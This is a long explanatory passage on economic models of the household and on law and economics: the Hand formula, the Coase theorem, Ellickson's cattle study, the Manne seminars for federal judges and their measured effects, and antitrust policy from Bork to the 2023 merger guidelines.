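If a household maximizes one utility function, its purchases depend on prices and its total income, not on who receives the money. Economists call this income pooling. In Becker's version, the head of the household brings it about by adjusting his gifts. Suppose a husband gets £300 a week and his wife £100, and he gives her £60. If the government takes £20 from him and pays it to her, he cuts his gift to £40, so she still has £160 to spend and he has £240.

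The first tests of income pooling compared households in which women controlled different shares of the income. In Brazil, Duncan Thomas found that children were healthier and less likely to die where their mothers controlled more of the family's unearned income. A defender of the unitary model could accept this result without giving up pooling, because unusually able or energetic mothers might both control more money and raise healthier children.

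A British reform in the late 1970s offered a better test. The government had supported families with children partly through income tax relief, which raised the take-home pay of the main earner, usually the father. It replaced this with child benefit, paid to mothers, typically in cash at the post office. An opponent told the House of Commons that the reform looked like "a father disbenefit scheme". Since the benefit went to all mothers regardless of ability or income, the objection to the Brazilian study did not apply.

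Shelly Lundberg, Robert Pollak and Terence Wales compared household spending in 1973–76 with spending in 1980–90, holding total expenditure constant. They used clothing because spending surveys record men's, women's and children's clothes separately but don't record who eats the food a household buys. After the reform, families spent substantially more on children's clothes, and more on women's clothes, relative to men's. Jennifer Ward-Batts later used more detailed data and found that spending on pipe tobacco and cigars, which mostly men smoked, had fallen.

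A single household utility function cannot produce this result, because the same total income at the same prices should buy the same things. Becker's own rule of fixed tastes was meant to exclude the explanation that families' tastes changed in those years. Other changes in Britain between the two periods may have affected the comparison, but Ward-Batts found no similar shift among married couples without children, which weakens that objection. The study is the work of two of Becker's critics, and Pollak himself calls the evidence against pooling "scant", though he adds that there is no evidence for it.

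### Bargaining between spouses

The models that replaced Becker's give each spouse a separate utility function. Marilyn Manser and Murray Brown, and independently Marjorie McElroy and Mary Horney, had proposed in the early 1980s that couples bargain. Each spouse has a threat point, the utility t he or she would get if they failed to agree. In the most common version, named after the mathematician John Nash, they reach the outcome that maximizes

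(u₁ − t₁)(u₂ − t₂).

Suppose a couple has £100 to divide, each person's utility equals the money they receive, and without an agreement the husband would have £40 and the wife £20. Agreeing gives them £40 more in total, which they split equally, so he gets £60 and she gets £40. If a reform shifts £10 of these no-agreement amounts from him to her, each would have £30 without an agreement, and they divide the £100 equally. Her share rises from £40 to £50 even though their total income is unchanged.

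Whether child benefit has this effect depends on what happens when a couple fails to agree. The early models assumed that the couple would divorce. But if the mother would receive the benefit after a divorce under either scheme, the reform changes neither spouse's threat point. Lundberg and Pollak showed that the two schemes would then have identical effects, which does not fit the British result. In their "separate spheres" model, the alternative to agreement is an uncooperative marriage, which Bergstrom described as "harsh words and burnt toast". Each spouse then pays for the things that custom assigns to him or her. If custom makes the mother responsible for the children, it matters whether she receives the benefit while married. To get this result, Lundberg and Pollak had to put social norms about men's and women's roles into the model.

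Pierre-André Chiappori's "collective" model avoids choosing a particular kind of bargaining. It assumes only that the couple reach a Pareto-efficient outcome, which in the usual case means acting as if they maximized

μu₁ + (1 − μ)u₂.

The weight μ reflects the first spouse's power and can depend on who receives the income. If μ never changes, the model reduces to a unitary one. Because the model assumes efficiency, it is less useful for studying how couples fail. For example, a couple may have to choose between two cities, one better for his career and the other for hers. Whoever gains from the move will have more bargaining power in later disagreements and cannot credibly promise not to use it. The couple may divorce even though they could have shared the gains in a way that both would have preferred.

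Lundberg and Pollak still described the unitary model as the standard economic model of the family in *Bargaining and Distribution in Marriage* (1996). By 2007, they reported that economists had turned to other approaches because the evidence contradicted income pooling.

### Admirers and critics

The *Journal of Economic Literature* had one economist and one sociologist review the *Treatise*, and both reviews were favourable. Hannan, the sociologist, wrote in *Families, Markets, and Social Structures* (1982) that Becker's approach "cuts through the romantic mist that so often blinds social scientists" to the hard choices families face. The publisher put the passage on the jacket of the enlarged edition. Pollak judged that by 2002 many family sociologists and demographers accepted maximizing and equilibrium as starting points, though more sociologists and demographers than economists still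 rejected one or the other.

Some of that disagreement was about whether tastes and opportunities can be separated. Pollak and the demographer Susan Watkins compared certain cultural explanations of fertility to a chemical compound, in which preferences and opportunities combine into something with its own properties. For example, if a woman's community makes a fourth child unthinkable, it is not obvious whether she doesn't want one or doesn't have the option.

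Economists were critical too. Paul Samuelson complained in 1976 that writing about fertility in the language of indifference curves was sterile and intimidated people outside economics. He preferred Richard Easterlin's hypothesis, in which people's own experience shapes their preferences, because it could explain the waves in American birth rates over the previous forty years.

Feminist economists objected most to the head of the household. Robin (2014), in *The Calculus of Their Consent*, quotes Deirdre McCloskey's remark that Becker's family has "one utility function — guess whose?" In an early paper, Becker had compared marriage to a firm in which the husband hires the wife, an analogy he later dropped. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued that his picture of the caring head was false because many men neglect the interests of their wives and daughters. Pollak replied that she was using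 "altruism" in its ordinary sense. In Becker's model, a man who gives his wife's welfare 1 per cent of the weight he gives his own still counts as an altruist. This definition answers Nussbaum's reading of the model but makes the model much less reassuring about how wives fare.

Bergmann (1995) made the broadest attack in *Becker's theory of the family*, published in the first issue of *Feminist Economics*. She argued that Becker left out too much and so reached obviously preposterous conclusions. She also thought that almost all neoclassical theory, the standard economics of maximizing and equilibrium, leads to the view that existing institutions are benign and that government intervention is useless or harmful. Frances Woolley, another feminist economist, urged her colleagues to distance themselves somewhat from Becker and use the same tools to build better models. Pollak agreed, arguing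 that the objectionable conclusions came from Becker's additional assumptions about the family.

The child-benefit study supports part of each position. Becker's model implied that paying the benefit to mothers would change nothing, and Bergmann was right to distrust it as a guide to policy. But the separate-spheres model, which also assumes that spouses maximize, implies that such a policy can work.

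Economists still use much of Becker's framework, but not his assumption that the head of the household decides everything. Their standard classification of research has a category called "Household Production and Intra-Household Allocation". It covers both Becker's subject and the question of how household members divide resources, which a single utility function leaves out. *Pioneering Feminist Economics* notes that feminist economics has had a separate code since 2006, among the approaches outside the mainstream. Some economists of the family have also moved closer to other disciplines. In *The Dynamics of Family Systems*, Platteau and Guirkinger draw extensively on family historians and remark that economists generally do not.

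Governments still have to decide whether to treat a couple as one unit. Universal Credit, which Britain has been introducing since 2013 in place of six means-tested benefits and tax credits, assesses a couple's resources and needs jointly. *Distribution of Money* (2021), a briefing by the Women's Budget Group, a campaign group, cites a 2010 European study in which about 30 per cent of couples did not fully pool their incomes. A joint assessment may show that such a couple has enough money even if one partner has very little to spend.

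## Economic analysis of legal rules

Becker had treated a criminal penalty as the price of an offence. Law and economics applies the same idea to the rest of the law, using microeconomics to predict the effects of legal rules and to judge them. If courts make drivers pay for the injuries they cause, careless driving costs more, so economists expect less of it. Rules about contracts, property and pollution also change what people gain or lose by an action, so economists could analyse them with theory they already had.

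Judges must decide even cases that statutes and precedents do not settle, often with only a word such as "reasonable" to go on. Economists proposed that a judge ask which decision would leave the parties with the greatest combined value.

### The price of carelessness

On 4 January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* sank off Manhattan with a cargo of flour. Men from a tug had secured her mooring lines badly, and she drifted against a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in her. Two tugs with pumps could have kept her afloat if anyone had been aboard to notice the leak, but her attendant had left the afternoon before. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a federal appeal in New York, Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner had also been careless.

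Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident, P, the loss if it happened, L, and the burden of adequate precautions, B. An owner is careless if he omits a precaution for which

B < PL.

Hand put no numbers into his formula. He reasoned that with crews constantly moving barges in and out of a crowded wartime harbour, somebody was likely to do the work badly. But he also said that the barge could not be the attendant's "prison". The Second Circuit held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless the attendant had an excuse. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

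Suppose a sinking would cost $100,000 and each watchman costs $2,000 a season.

| Watchmen | Their cost | Chance of sinking | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 10% | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 1 | $2,000 | 4% | $4,000 | $6,000 |
| 2 | $4,000 | 3% | $3,000 | $7,000 |

An owner with no watchman is careless, since hiring one would have cost $2,000 and reduced the expected loss by $6,000. But a court that compares totals will also condemn an owner with one watchman, because two would have cost $4,000, less than the original expected loss of $10,000. The second watchman is a waste of money, since he costs $2,000 and reduces the expected loss by only $1,000. Comparing totals can also excuse a careless owner, who might argue that he need not hire any watchmen because guarding the barge properly would take six, at $12,000, more than the $10,000 at risk. The correct version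 is marginal and requires each additional precaution that costs less than the amount by which it reduces the expected loss. Here it requires one watchman, which gives the lowest total cost of precautions and expected loss.

The same owner would also hire one watchman under strict liability, where he pays for every accident whether or not he was careless, because that is his cheapest choice. The two rules differ in who bears the remaining $4,000 of expected loss. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980 that this difference affects how many barges people operate. An owner who pays only when he is careless can ignore the accidents that happen despite his care, so he may run too many barges.

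Guido Calabresi, a Yale lawyer who had also studied economics, took a broader approach to accidents. He published his first article on them in 1961 and became the field's main founder outside Chicago. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) he proposed that, subject to the demands of justice, the law should minimize the combined costs of accidents and their prevention. One way to do this is to hold liable the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who can weigh the risk and act on it at the lowest cost. A judge may find it easier to identify that party than to estimate P and L. Hand himself conceded in 1949 that the burden of precaution was the only one of his three quantities that could ever be measured, and that even it often could not be.

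### Cattle and crops

Economists had usually treated the owner of a smoky factory as the cause of the harm and proposed to tax him or make him pay damages. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected that harm is reciprocal. In one of his English cases, a confectioner's machinery disturbed a doctor, but only after the doctor built a consulting room beside it. Protecting the doctor would harm the confectioner, so Coase saw the problem as how to avoid the more serious harm.

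Suppose a rancher's cattle will destroy $100 of a farmer's crops, and the rancher can prevent this with a $60 fence. If he is liable for the damage, he builds the fence, because $60 is less than $100. If he is not liable, the farmer will pay up to $100 for a fence, and the rancher will accept anything over $60. They might agree on $80. The rancher then ends up $60 poorer if he is liable and $20 richer if he is not, but he builds the fence either way. Stigler later named this result the Coase theorem.

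Now suppose bargaining costs $50. The fence would save only $40 more than it costs, so a bargain is no longer worth making. If the rancher is liable, he still builds the fence, since he needs nobody's agreement. If he is not, he lets his cattle eat the crops, and the two neighbours together lose the $40 that the fence would have saved.

Coase also showed that the farmer may be the one who should give way. If a crop sells for $12 and costs $10 to grow, the farmer makes $2. If the rancher is liable for cattle that would destroy $3 worth of the crop, both would gain if the rancher paid the farmer $2.50 to leave the field unplanted. The parties could find this solution themselves, but a court that only ordered compensation every year would miss it.

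Many readers remembered only the world of bargaining without costs, which Coase called very unrealistic. He also compared bargaining with other arrangements, such as one firm buying both properties, government regulation, and doing nothing about the harm. All of them have costs, and he thought economists could choose between them only by studying how each worked in practice. He wrote that where bargaining is expensive, courts directly influence economic activity and should therefore consider the consequences of their decisions, as far as they can without making the law too uncertain.

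In 1972 Calabresi and Douglas Melamed extended the argument from who holds a right to how courts protect it. Suppose the fence costs $140 instead of $60, the crops are still worth $100, and bargaining still costs $50. Under what they called a liability rule, the court awards damages, so the rancher pays the farmer $100 and builds no fence. Under a property rule, the farmer can get an order to keep the cattle out, and the rancher needs the farmer's consent to let them in. A deal would save the two of them $40 but cost $50 to negotiate, so the rancher spends $140 to protect crops worth $100. Damages work better here if the court values the crops correctly.

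Courts usually protect contracts with damages as well, and this led to the theory of efficient breach. Suppose a seller has promised a machine to Ann for $100, and it is worth $120 to her. Before she pays, Bob offers $150. If the seller breaks his promise, he owes Ann her lost gain of $20 and keeps $130, which is $30 more than she would have paid him. Ann is as well off as if she had received the machine, which goes to Bob. If bargaining cost nothing, a court could order the seller to deliver and Ann would resell the machine to Bob, so the case for allowing breach depends on that resale being expensive. It also depends on damages covering Ann's loss, and in the United States they often fall short because she normally has to pay her own lawyer. Some critics also object that a promise to deliver a machine is not a promise either to deliver it or to pay damages.

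### Beyond the shadow of the law

Legal economists used arguments like these to claim that economics predicts how people respond to legal rules, and that the common law (the rules judges develop case by case) tends towards efficiency. They also argued that judges should aim to maximize wealth, but a person can reject that advice and still accept the first claim.

Some evidence supports the claim about prediction. Steven Cheung reported in 1973 that beekeepers and fruit growers in Washington State had contracts for pollination, although economists had long used bees and orchards as an example of neighbours who benefit each other without payment. In laboratory experiments that Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer published in 1982, pairs of students usually found the outcome with the largest joint payoff, but many pairs split the money equally even when one student had a legal right to more.

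Ellickson (1986), in *Of Coase and Cattle*, tested the theory on farmers and ranchers in Shasta County, in northern California. The county had changed the rule in Coase's example dozens of times since 1945. In "open range" a rancher was generally not liable if his cattle strayed by accident onto unfenced land. When the county's elected board "closed" an area, he became strictly liable there. Ellickson, a law professor who had worked mainly within law and economics, did 73 interviews, most in 1982, and checked them against court files and aerial photographs.

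Ellickson found that, as Coase's example predicts, closing the range did not affect the fences between farms and ranches. But residents ignored the new rule rather than bargaining around it, because learning and enforcing the law cost too much for the sums at stake. Coase's example assumed that transaction costs were low, whereas in Ellickson's view the result held because they were high.

Almost everyone believed that a rancher should control his animals, whatever the law. A landowner who found a stray telephoned its owner, who came promptly and apologized. Sometimes the animal stayed for months, eating perhaps $10 to $100 of feed, and the landowner asked for nothing. Two neighbours who lose similar amounts of grass to each other's cattle come out even, and they save the cost of making claims. Where the losses were unequal, people kept a rough mental account that also covered water, fence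 repairs and other favours. One man lost between $300 and $500 of hay to the cattle of a rancher whom Ellickson calls Frank Ellis. He refused hay in return because he preferred to have Ellis in his debt.

Neighbours first punished offenders with gossip. If that failed, they might drive the offender's cattle somewhere inconvenient or threaten to shoot them, and two people had shot some. One resident said that others had been stealing Ellis's cattle. Neighbours hardly ever sued. Ellickson found two disputes over straying cattle in which the victim had hired a lawyer, and in both, all the parties were outsiders or known as odd characters.

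Nobody he met had a complete working knowledge of the law. Of 25 landowners he asked, 21 knew whether they lived in open or closed range, but most wrongly thought that an owner in open range was never liable. Such an owner was liable if he drove his cattle onto a neighbour's land on purpose, or if they broke through a lawful fence. The judges, lawyers and insurance adjusters did worse in some respects. They wrongly thought that an owner in closed range was liable only if he had been careless, and one adjuster thought the whole county was closed.

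Ellickson acknowledged that he interviewed only 28 landowners and did not choose them at random. There is also some evidence that the law mattered more than he concluded. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, an essay on the book he developed from the study, notes that some traditional cattlemen gave up their grazing leases after a closure because they feared being liable when cars hit their animals. Ellickson concluded that a closure barely changed that risk, so a mistaken belief about the law seems to have changed how they used land.

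Scholars in the law and society movement, who study law with the methods of sociology and anthropology, would have found much of this familiar. Stewart Macaulay reported in 1963 that Wisconsin businessmen often settled disputes without regard to contract law. Ellickson confessed a "disloyal suspicion" that these scholars would have predicted his findings better than legal economists. The two groups had separate journals and conferences and seldom read each other's work.

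Ellickson's explanation still kept much of the economists' model. Neighbours who expect to deal with each other for decades have good reason to cooperate, and he proposed that the norms of close-knit groups tend to maximize their members' total wealth. In *Order Without Law* (1991) he directed this argument against "legal centralism", which *Beastly Neighbors*, a review essay on the book, describes as the belief that the state is the basis of political organization and that law forms a single hierarchy of norms. Other legal economists began studying norms during the 1990s. Lisa Bernstein, for example, examined how diamond traders enforced their own rules without going to court. In *Cows in the Corn, Pigs in the Garden*, a historical study of straying animals in Britain's former colonies, Karsten considers both Coase's and Ellickson's models flawed and notes that both rely on rational "Economic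 Man".

### Why the common law might be efficient

Posner had read a large sample of American accident cases from before Hand's time and concluded that judges had already been applying something like Hand's formula. In *Economic Analysis of Law* he extended this claim to much of the common law. But judges seldom mentioned efficiency, so he had to explain how they had achieved it.

In 1977 Paul Rubin and George Priest each used the behaviour of litigants to explain how the law could become more efficient even if judges knew no economics. Inefficient rules cause larger losses, so people have more reason to fight over them in court instead of settling. Suppose litigants challenge 40 per cent of inefficient rules each year but only 10 per cent of efficient ones, and judges decide every challenge by tossing a coin. Then 20 per cent of the inefficient rules become efficient each year, while 5 per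 cent of the efficient ones become inefficient. The share of efficient rules settles at 80 per cent, where the changes in each direction balance, because 5 per cent of 80 equals 20 per cent of 20.

This mechanism depends on who is litigating. An insurance company expects to face the same rule in thousands of cases, while an injured pedestrian expects to face it once, so the company will spend more to obtain a favourable precedent. Rubin recognized that when only one side has a lasting interest in a rule, the law will gradually come to favour that side, whether or not the result is efficient.

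The efficiency claim is also hard to test, because it is easy to think of an efficient purpose for a rule. Ellickson suggests one for California's open range. In 1850 the state had many cattle and few fields, so fencing the fields was cheaper than fencing the cattle. In England, which had many fields, fencing the cattle was cheaper. As farming spread in California, the legislature closed the range in one county after another, which fits the theory. But farmers were also gaining votes in those years, and legislators may simply have done what farmers wanted. The open range is also an awkward example for Posner, because he expected efficient rules from judges more than from legislatures.

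### Is wealth worth maximizing?

In 1979 Posner argued that wealth maximization was also a sound moral principle for judges. He defined wealth as the value of everything in society, measured by what people would pay for things they lack or accept for things they own. A decision that increases this total passes the Kaldor-Hicks test even if the losers receive no compensation.

In *Is Wealth a Value?*, Dworkin (1980) replied with an example. Derek is poor and ill, and a book is one of his few comforts, but he would sell it for $2 because he needs medicine. Amartya is rich and would pay $3 for it on the off chance that he might read it. If an official takes the book from Derek and gives it to Amartya without payment, society's wealth rises by $1. Dworkin denied that this makes society better in any respect. He thought there was no gain to weigh against the unfairness to Derek, because money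 measures how much people can and will pay for a thing, not how much good it does them.

Critics also objected that a judge could not use the principle to decide who should own what in the first place. If Derek were richer, he might refuse to sell the book for less than $5, and giving it to Amartya would then reduce wealth. The values that a judge is supposed to add up therefore depend on an earlier distribution of property, which needs some other justification.

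Posner's *The Value of Wealth* (1980) answered Dworkin and the lawyer Anthony Kronman. In another article that year, Posner argued that people consent to efficient rules in advance, much as someone who buys a lottery ticket accepts the risk of losing. A driver may lose one case under a rule that requires proof of carelessness but still prefer the rule because it lowers his insurance premiums. The analogy is weaker for people who never had a choice of rules, and weaker still for those who could expect to lose from the start, such as pedestrians who do not drive. In *The Problems of Jurisprudence* (1990), Posner gave up the claim that wealth maximization was a complete moral theory. He still recommended it to judges in common-law fields, on the practical ground that they were better placed to increase wealth than to redistribute it.

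Calabresi had never treated wealth as valuable in itself. In *The Future of Law and Economics* (2016), he distinguished two ways of combining the disciplines. In the first, which he called the economic analysis of law, scholars judge legal rules by existing economic theory and tend to call the rules irrational when the two conflict. In the second, which he called law and economics, they also consider whether the theory has left something out. Ellickson's work in Shasta County is a good example of the second approach.

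### Distribution and power

The law-and-political-economy movement, which began at Yale in the late 2010s, revived the argument about distribution. In a 2020 article in the *Yale Law Journal*, Jedediah Britton-Purdy, David Singh Grewal, Amy Kapczynski and Sabeel Rahman argued that legal scholars had made efficiency the standard in fields such as contract, property and antitrust, and had left economic inequality to others. They wanted lawyers to ask who holds power in a market and how the law gave it to them.

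Suppose a city must put a noisy bus depot in one of two districts, one rich and one poor, each with 100 households. Each rich household would pay $300 to keep the depot away and each poor household $50, although the noise is equally unpleasant for both. A planner who adds up these sums will put the depot in the poor district, because households there would pay a total of $5,000 to avoid it, compared with $30,000 in the rich district. If planners always use this method, poor districts will usually get the depot.

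Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell had given the standard reply in 1994. On their argument, the city should put the depot in the poor district and help poor people through taxes and benefits. If each rich household paid $100 to a poor one, both groups would be better off than with the depot in the rich district. Kaplow and Shavell added that a legal rule favouring the poor discourages people from earning more, as an income tax does, and also distorts the activity it governs.

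Legal economists also warn that a rule meant to help weaker parties can hurt them. Suppose a law requires landlords to provide a service that costs $50 a month and that tenants value at $30. If landlords raise the rent by $50, tenants end up $20 worse off. How much of the cost landlords can pass on depends on the local market, so the argument is a reason to collect evidence before adopting such a law, not a general case against it.

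The reply about taxes assumes that somebody will make the transfer. Lee Fennell and Richard McAdams argued in 2016 that legal economists had forgotten to apply Coase's lesson about bargaining costs to politics. Because political bargaining has costs too, a legislature may never compensate the people who lose from an efficient rule. A judge or regulator who leaves distribution to the tax system has then, in practice, decided that those people will bear the loss.

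## How economics reached American judges and antitrust law

Most federal judges of the 1970s had left law school before much economics was taught there. Henry Manne, a law professor trained at Chicago, set out to teach them. In 1974 he founded the Law and Economics Center at the University of Miami, which later moved to Emory and then to George Mason University. From 1976 to 1998 the Center ran an Economics Institute for Federal Judges, which almost half of all federal judges attended. In *Ideas Have Consequences*, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026) used the attendance records to study whether a short course in economics changes judges' decisions.

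### Two weeks at a beach hotel

The Center paid the judges' expenses and invited their families. The course lasted three weeks at first and never less than two, and classes sometimes ended at ten at night. Judges studied supply and demand, property rights, the Coase theorem, monopoly, regulation and some statistics. Milton Friedman, Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz taught there, as did Paul Samuelson, who was well to their left politically. George Priest, another instructor, wrote that "a liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous." Manne chose the topics, and Samuelson usually talked about personal investment.

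In their 2024 manuscript, Ash, Chen and Naidu quote one of Alchian's lessons. He asked the judges to imagine a capsule that would clean all the air in Los Angeles, and said he would refuse to crush it because poor black tenants would have to pay $20 a month more in rent. Cleaner air may well raise rents, but the landlords would gain what the tenants lost, and everyone would breathe better, so the capsule easily passes the Kaldor-Hicks test. Alchian was objecting to its effect on the poor, and legal economists usually tell judges to leave such effects to the tax system.

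Corporations and conservative foundations provided much of the money for Manne's seminars. Manne recalled that he wrote to eleven large companies, stressing antitrust (the law against monopolies and cartels) and asking each for $10,000, and that all eleven paid within weeks. By 1980 the *Washington Post* counted 105 corporate donors, many of them regular litigants in the federal courts. According to The Intercept's *Corporate-Funded Judicial Boot Camp Made Sitting Federal Judges More Conservative* (2018), critics called the seminars propaganda, while Manne insisted they were nonpartisan.

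Manne admitted judges in the order they applied, partly so that nobody could accuse him of recruiting judges hearing donors' cases. From 1977 until the late 1980s he had more applicants than places. Judges appointed by both parties came, and many were enthusiastic. Ruth Bader Ginsburg thanked him for "lifting the veil on such mysteries as regression analyses". District Judge Robert Carter, who called himself a social progressive, thought the instructors had "Neanderthal views on race and social policy" but said they had taught him to weigh the cost of a social good against the gain.

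### Before and after the course

A simple comparison of judges who attended with judges who did not would be misleading, because the two groups already differed. Ash and colleagues therefore compared attenders with other attenders who went in different years. They used about 200,000 cases from the circuit courts, which hear appeals in panels of three, and about a million criminal sentences from the district courts, which hold trials. Their basic model is

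outcome = judge effect + court-year effect + γ × (1 after the course, 0 before) + error.

Suppose Judge Adams takes the course in 1980 and Judge Baker, on the same court, takes it in 1985. Between the late 1970s and the early 1980s, Adams's rate of voting against federal agencies rises from 30 to 50 per cent, and Baker's from 40 to 44. The judge effects remove the lasting difference between the two judges. The court-year effect removes the four-point rise they share, which may come from new precedents or a different mix of cases. The remaining 16 points are γ, the estimated effect of the course. The comparison is fair if Adams's voting was not already changing for some other reason. The queue for places makes that more plausible, because it partly determined when a judge could go. Because Baker later takes the course too, the method is suited only to estimating effects in the first few years.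 It also cannot show how judges who never applied would have responded.

The researchers first measured how close the language of each opinion came to a list of terms, such as "externality" and "transaction costs", that Ellickson had compiled to identify law-and-economics articles. Because judges rarely use these exact terms, the researchers used an algorithm that places words appearing in similar contexts close together. After the course, opinions moved about 0.3 standard deviations closer to the list, and nearly half a standard deviation closer before 1987, when the ideas were newer. The judges had taken up economic concepts without the methods for testing them, since their use of statistical language did not increase and may have fallen.

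Circuit judges also became about 16 percentage points more likely to vote against the agencies that enforce labour and environmental law, which the law-and-economics movement had often criticized. This is a large change for a two-week course, but the course may not have caused all of it. In three of the four main versions of the analysis, judges were already turning against the agencies in the three years before they attended. Some reasonable changes to the model, such as allowing each judge a separate trend, remove this earlier trend but not the effect. Ash and colleagues still concede that some judges may have signed up because their views were already shifting.

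Both results depend on counting each year of a judge's work equally, however many cases the judge heard. Neither holds if every case counts equally, although both hold if the researchers only limit the most extreme weights. The effect on language also disappears when the comparison group includes judges who never attended the course, possibly because those judges were learning law and economics elsewhere. If so, the course mainly sped up a change that would have happened anyway.

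In the district courts, convicted defendants became about 6 percentage points more likely to go to prison after their judge had taken the course. The rise was about 8 points for crimes other than drug offences. It was smaller and statistically unclear for drug offences, which Friedman told the judges should be legal. This result holds when the weights are changed and when judges who never attended are included. The rise was hard to predict, because the course said little about crime and Becker had preferred fines to prison. But federal judges have limited power to impose fines, so a judge who wanted to deter crime had few options other than prison.

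Ash and colleagues attribute these changes to the persuasive force of economics as a rigorous discipline, but their data can't separate the effect of the ideas from the influence of the people and organizations that judges encountered along with them. The Center kept sending judges material and inviting them to further workshops, and Republican appointees who attended were more likely to join the Federalist Society, a network of conservative lawyers.

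The evidence for the programme's total influence is much weaker than the evidence for its effects on particular outcomes. The researchers calculated from a small sample of hand-coded cases that the programme might explain a tenth of the rise in conservative voting on the circuit courts since the 1970s. They assumed that it made judges 5 percentage points more likely to vote conservatively in economic cases, but the standard error is 7 points, so the true effect could easily be zero. An earlier draft, which The Intercept reported in 2018, put the share at 28 to 42 per cent.

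### Consumer welfare in antitrust law

The donors had cared most about antitrust, but the study found little evidence of an effect on antitrust rulings. Only about 100 antitrust cases were close enough in time to a judge's attendance, and most estimates leaned towards leniency but were too imprecise to support a conclusion. Economists had other routes into antitrust, including scholarship, expert testimony and the Supreme Court.

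The main American antitrust statutes are short and vague. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements in restraint of trade, and the Clayton Act of 1914 forbids mergers that may "substantially lessen competition". In the 1960s the Supreme Court read them as protecting small firms as well as buyers. In *United States v. Von's Grocery* (1966) it ruled against a merger between two grocery chains that together had 7.5 per cent of sales in the Los Angeles area. Robert Bork, a Yale law professor, thought such rulings protected inefficient shops from competition at their customers' expense. In *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978) he argued that judges should pursue a single goal, which he called consumer welfare.

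Bork's term "consumer welfare" is misleading because he counted producers' gains too. Suppose two firms together sell 100,000 lamps a year at $10 each, which is what each lamp costs to make. They merge, their cost falls to $9, they raise the price to $11, and sales drop to 90,000. Buyers lose $90,000 on the lamps they still buy and about $5,000 from the purchases they give up. The merged firm makes $180,000. The merger passes Bork's test because the total gain is $85,000, but it would fail a test that counts only buyers. His standard was in effect the Kaldor-Hicks test under a more attractive name. Courts and agencies have more often used "consumer welfare" in its ordinary sense and asked whether buyers will pay more or get less.

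The Supreme Court was already moving in Bork's direction. In *Continental T.V. v. GTE Sylvania* (1977), it stopped treating a manufacturer's limits on where dealers may sell as automatically illegal and told judges to weigh their effects on competition. Two years later, in *Reiter v. Sonotone*, it cited Bork and called the Sherman Act a "consumer welfare prescription". In *Brooke Group* (1993), it ruled that a firm accused of driving out rivals with low prices is liable only if it priced below cost and could expect to recover its losses later. In *Leegin* (2007), it dropped a 1911 ban on manufacturers setting minimum retail prices. The majority accepted the economists' argument that discounters can free-ride on shops that spend money on service. Justice Breyer asked in dissent how often this happens.

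*Sylvania* and *Leegin* required courts to examine economic effects instead of applying simple prohibitions, and *Brooke Group* made predatory pricing harder to prove. Such rulings also gave economists a great deal of work as expert witnesses.

### The challenge since 2017

Lina Khan, then a student at Yale, attacked the consumer welfare standard in "Amazon's Antitrust Paradox" (2017). She argued that judges who look mainly at prices will miss the danger from a firm whose investors let it forgo profits for years to grow, and whose rivals depend on its website and warehouses. The *Brooke Group* test rests on the assumption that such a firm will want to recover its losses soon and from the same customers. Khan wanted the law to protect the structure of markets, and with it workers, suppliers and small businesses.

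Bork's defenders reply that a judge with several goals can justify almost any result, and that consumer welfare, properly understood, already includes quality and innovation. Some critics of the Chicago School also want to keep the consumer standard. Herbert Hovenkamp and Fiona Scott Morton, a lawyer and an economist, argued in 2019 that the Chicago School had corrected mistakes of the 1960s but had not kept up with later economics. Suresh Naidu made a similar point about judges, telling The Intercept that "law and economics in the judiciary got fossilized" while economics moved on.

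Khan became chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2021. The FTC shares merger enforcement with the Department of Justice, and in 2023 the two agencies issued new guidelines on which mergers they would challenge. The guidelines measure concentration by adding up the squares of firms' market shares. If six firms have shares of 30, 20, 20, 10, 10 and 10 per cent, the index is 2,000, and a merger of two of the smallest raises it to 2,200. Under the 2010 guidelines, the agencies presumed harm only above 2,500. Under the 2023 guidelines, they presume it above 1,800 if the merger adds more than 100 points, so they would presume that this merger is harmful. The agencies had returned to the threshold the Justice Department adopted in 1982, when Chicago's influence was already strong. The guidelines also tell staff to consider harm to workers, but they do not bind the courts.

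Under President Trump's second administration, the agencies have changed their methods more than their stated test. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* for the third quarter of 2026 still treats the 2023 guidelines as current. Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026) describes the agencies as more willing to settle and faster to review mergers. However, the FTC also won a court order in August against the purchase of Liquid Nails by the maker of Loctite, its main competitor in construction adhesives. The Justice Department's antitrust division has had no confirmed head since Gail Slater left in February, and Mondaq's *Merger Enforcement Under Trump 2.0* reports allegations of political interference in the division's decisions.

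State governments have filled part of the gap in federal enforcement. When the Justice Department declined to challenge Paramount Skydance's $110 billion purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, twelve states sued. They settled in September for commitments that included releasing 30 films a year in cinemas and creating an editorial board of journalists for CBS and CNN. Newsroom independence is hard to justify as a remedy for higher cinema ticket prices, and is closer to the wider concerns of Bork's critics.

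Courts still rely heavily on cost-benefit reasoning. In February 2026 a federal judge in Texas struck down a longer form that the FTC had required companies to file before large mergers. According to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In U.S. Merger Enforcement* (2026), he ruled that the FTC had not shown that the form's benefits reasonably outweighed its costs, and noted that the agency could not name one illegal merger the form would have caught. The FTC has appealed.

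### Did the decisions improve?

The estimate of 16 points does not show whether judges who began voting against the Environmental Protection Agency more often were correcting an old mistake or making a new one, and Ash and colleagues leave the question open. They did find that other judges cited attenders' opinions no more often after the course. For sentencing, later research gives some reason to doubt that the change corrected a mistake, since the severity of punishment seems to deter much less than its likelihood, which a trial judge cannot change.

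The best evidence of improvement comes from antitrust. Baye and Wright (2011), in *Is Antitrust Too Complicated for Generalist Judges?*, examined 714 rulings from 1996 to 2006. They reasoned that a losing party, advised by its own economists, will pay for an appeal only if it thinks the judge made a mistake that a higher court would correct. Losing parties appealed 22.7 per cent of rulings by judges who had taken the Center's basic training, compared with 35.5 per cent of other rulings.

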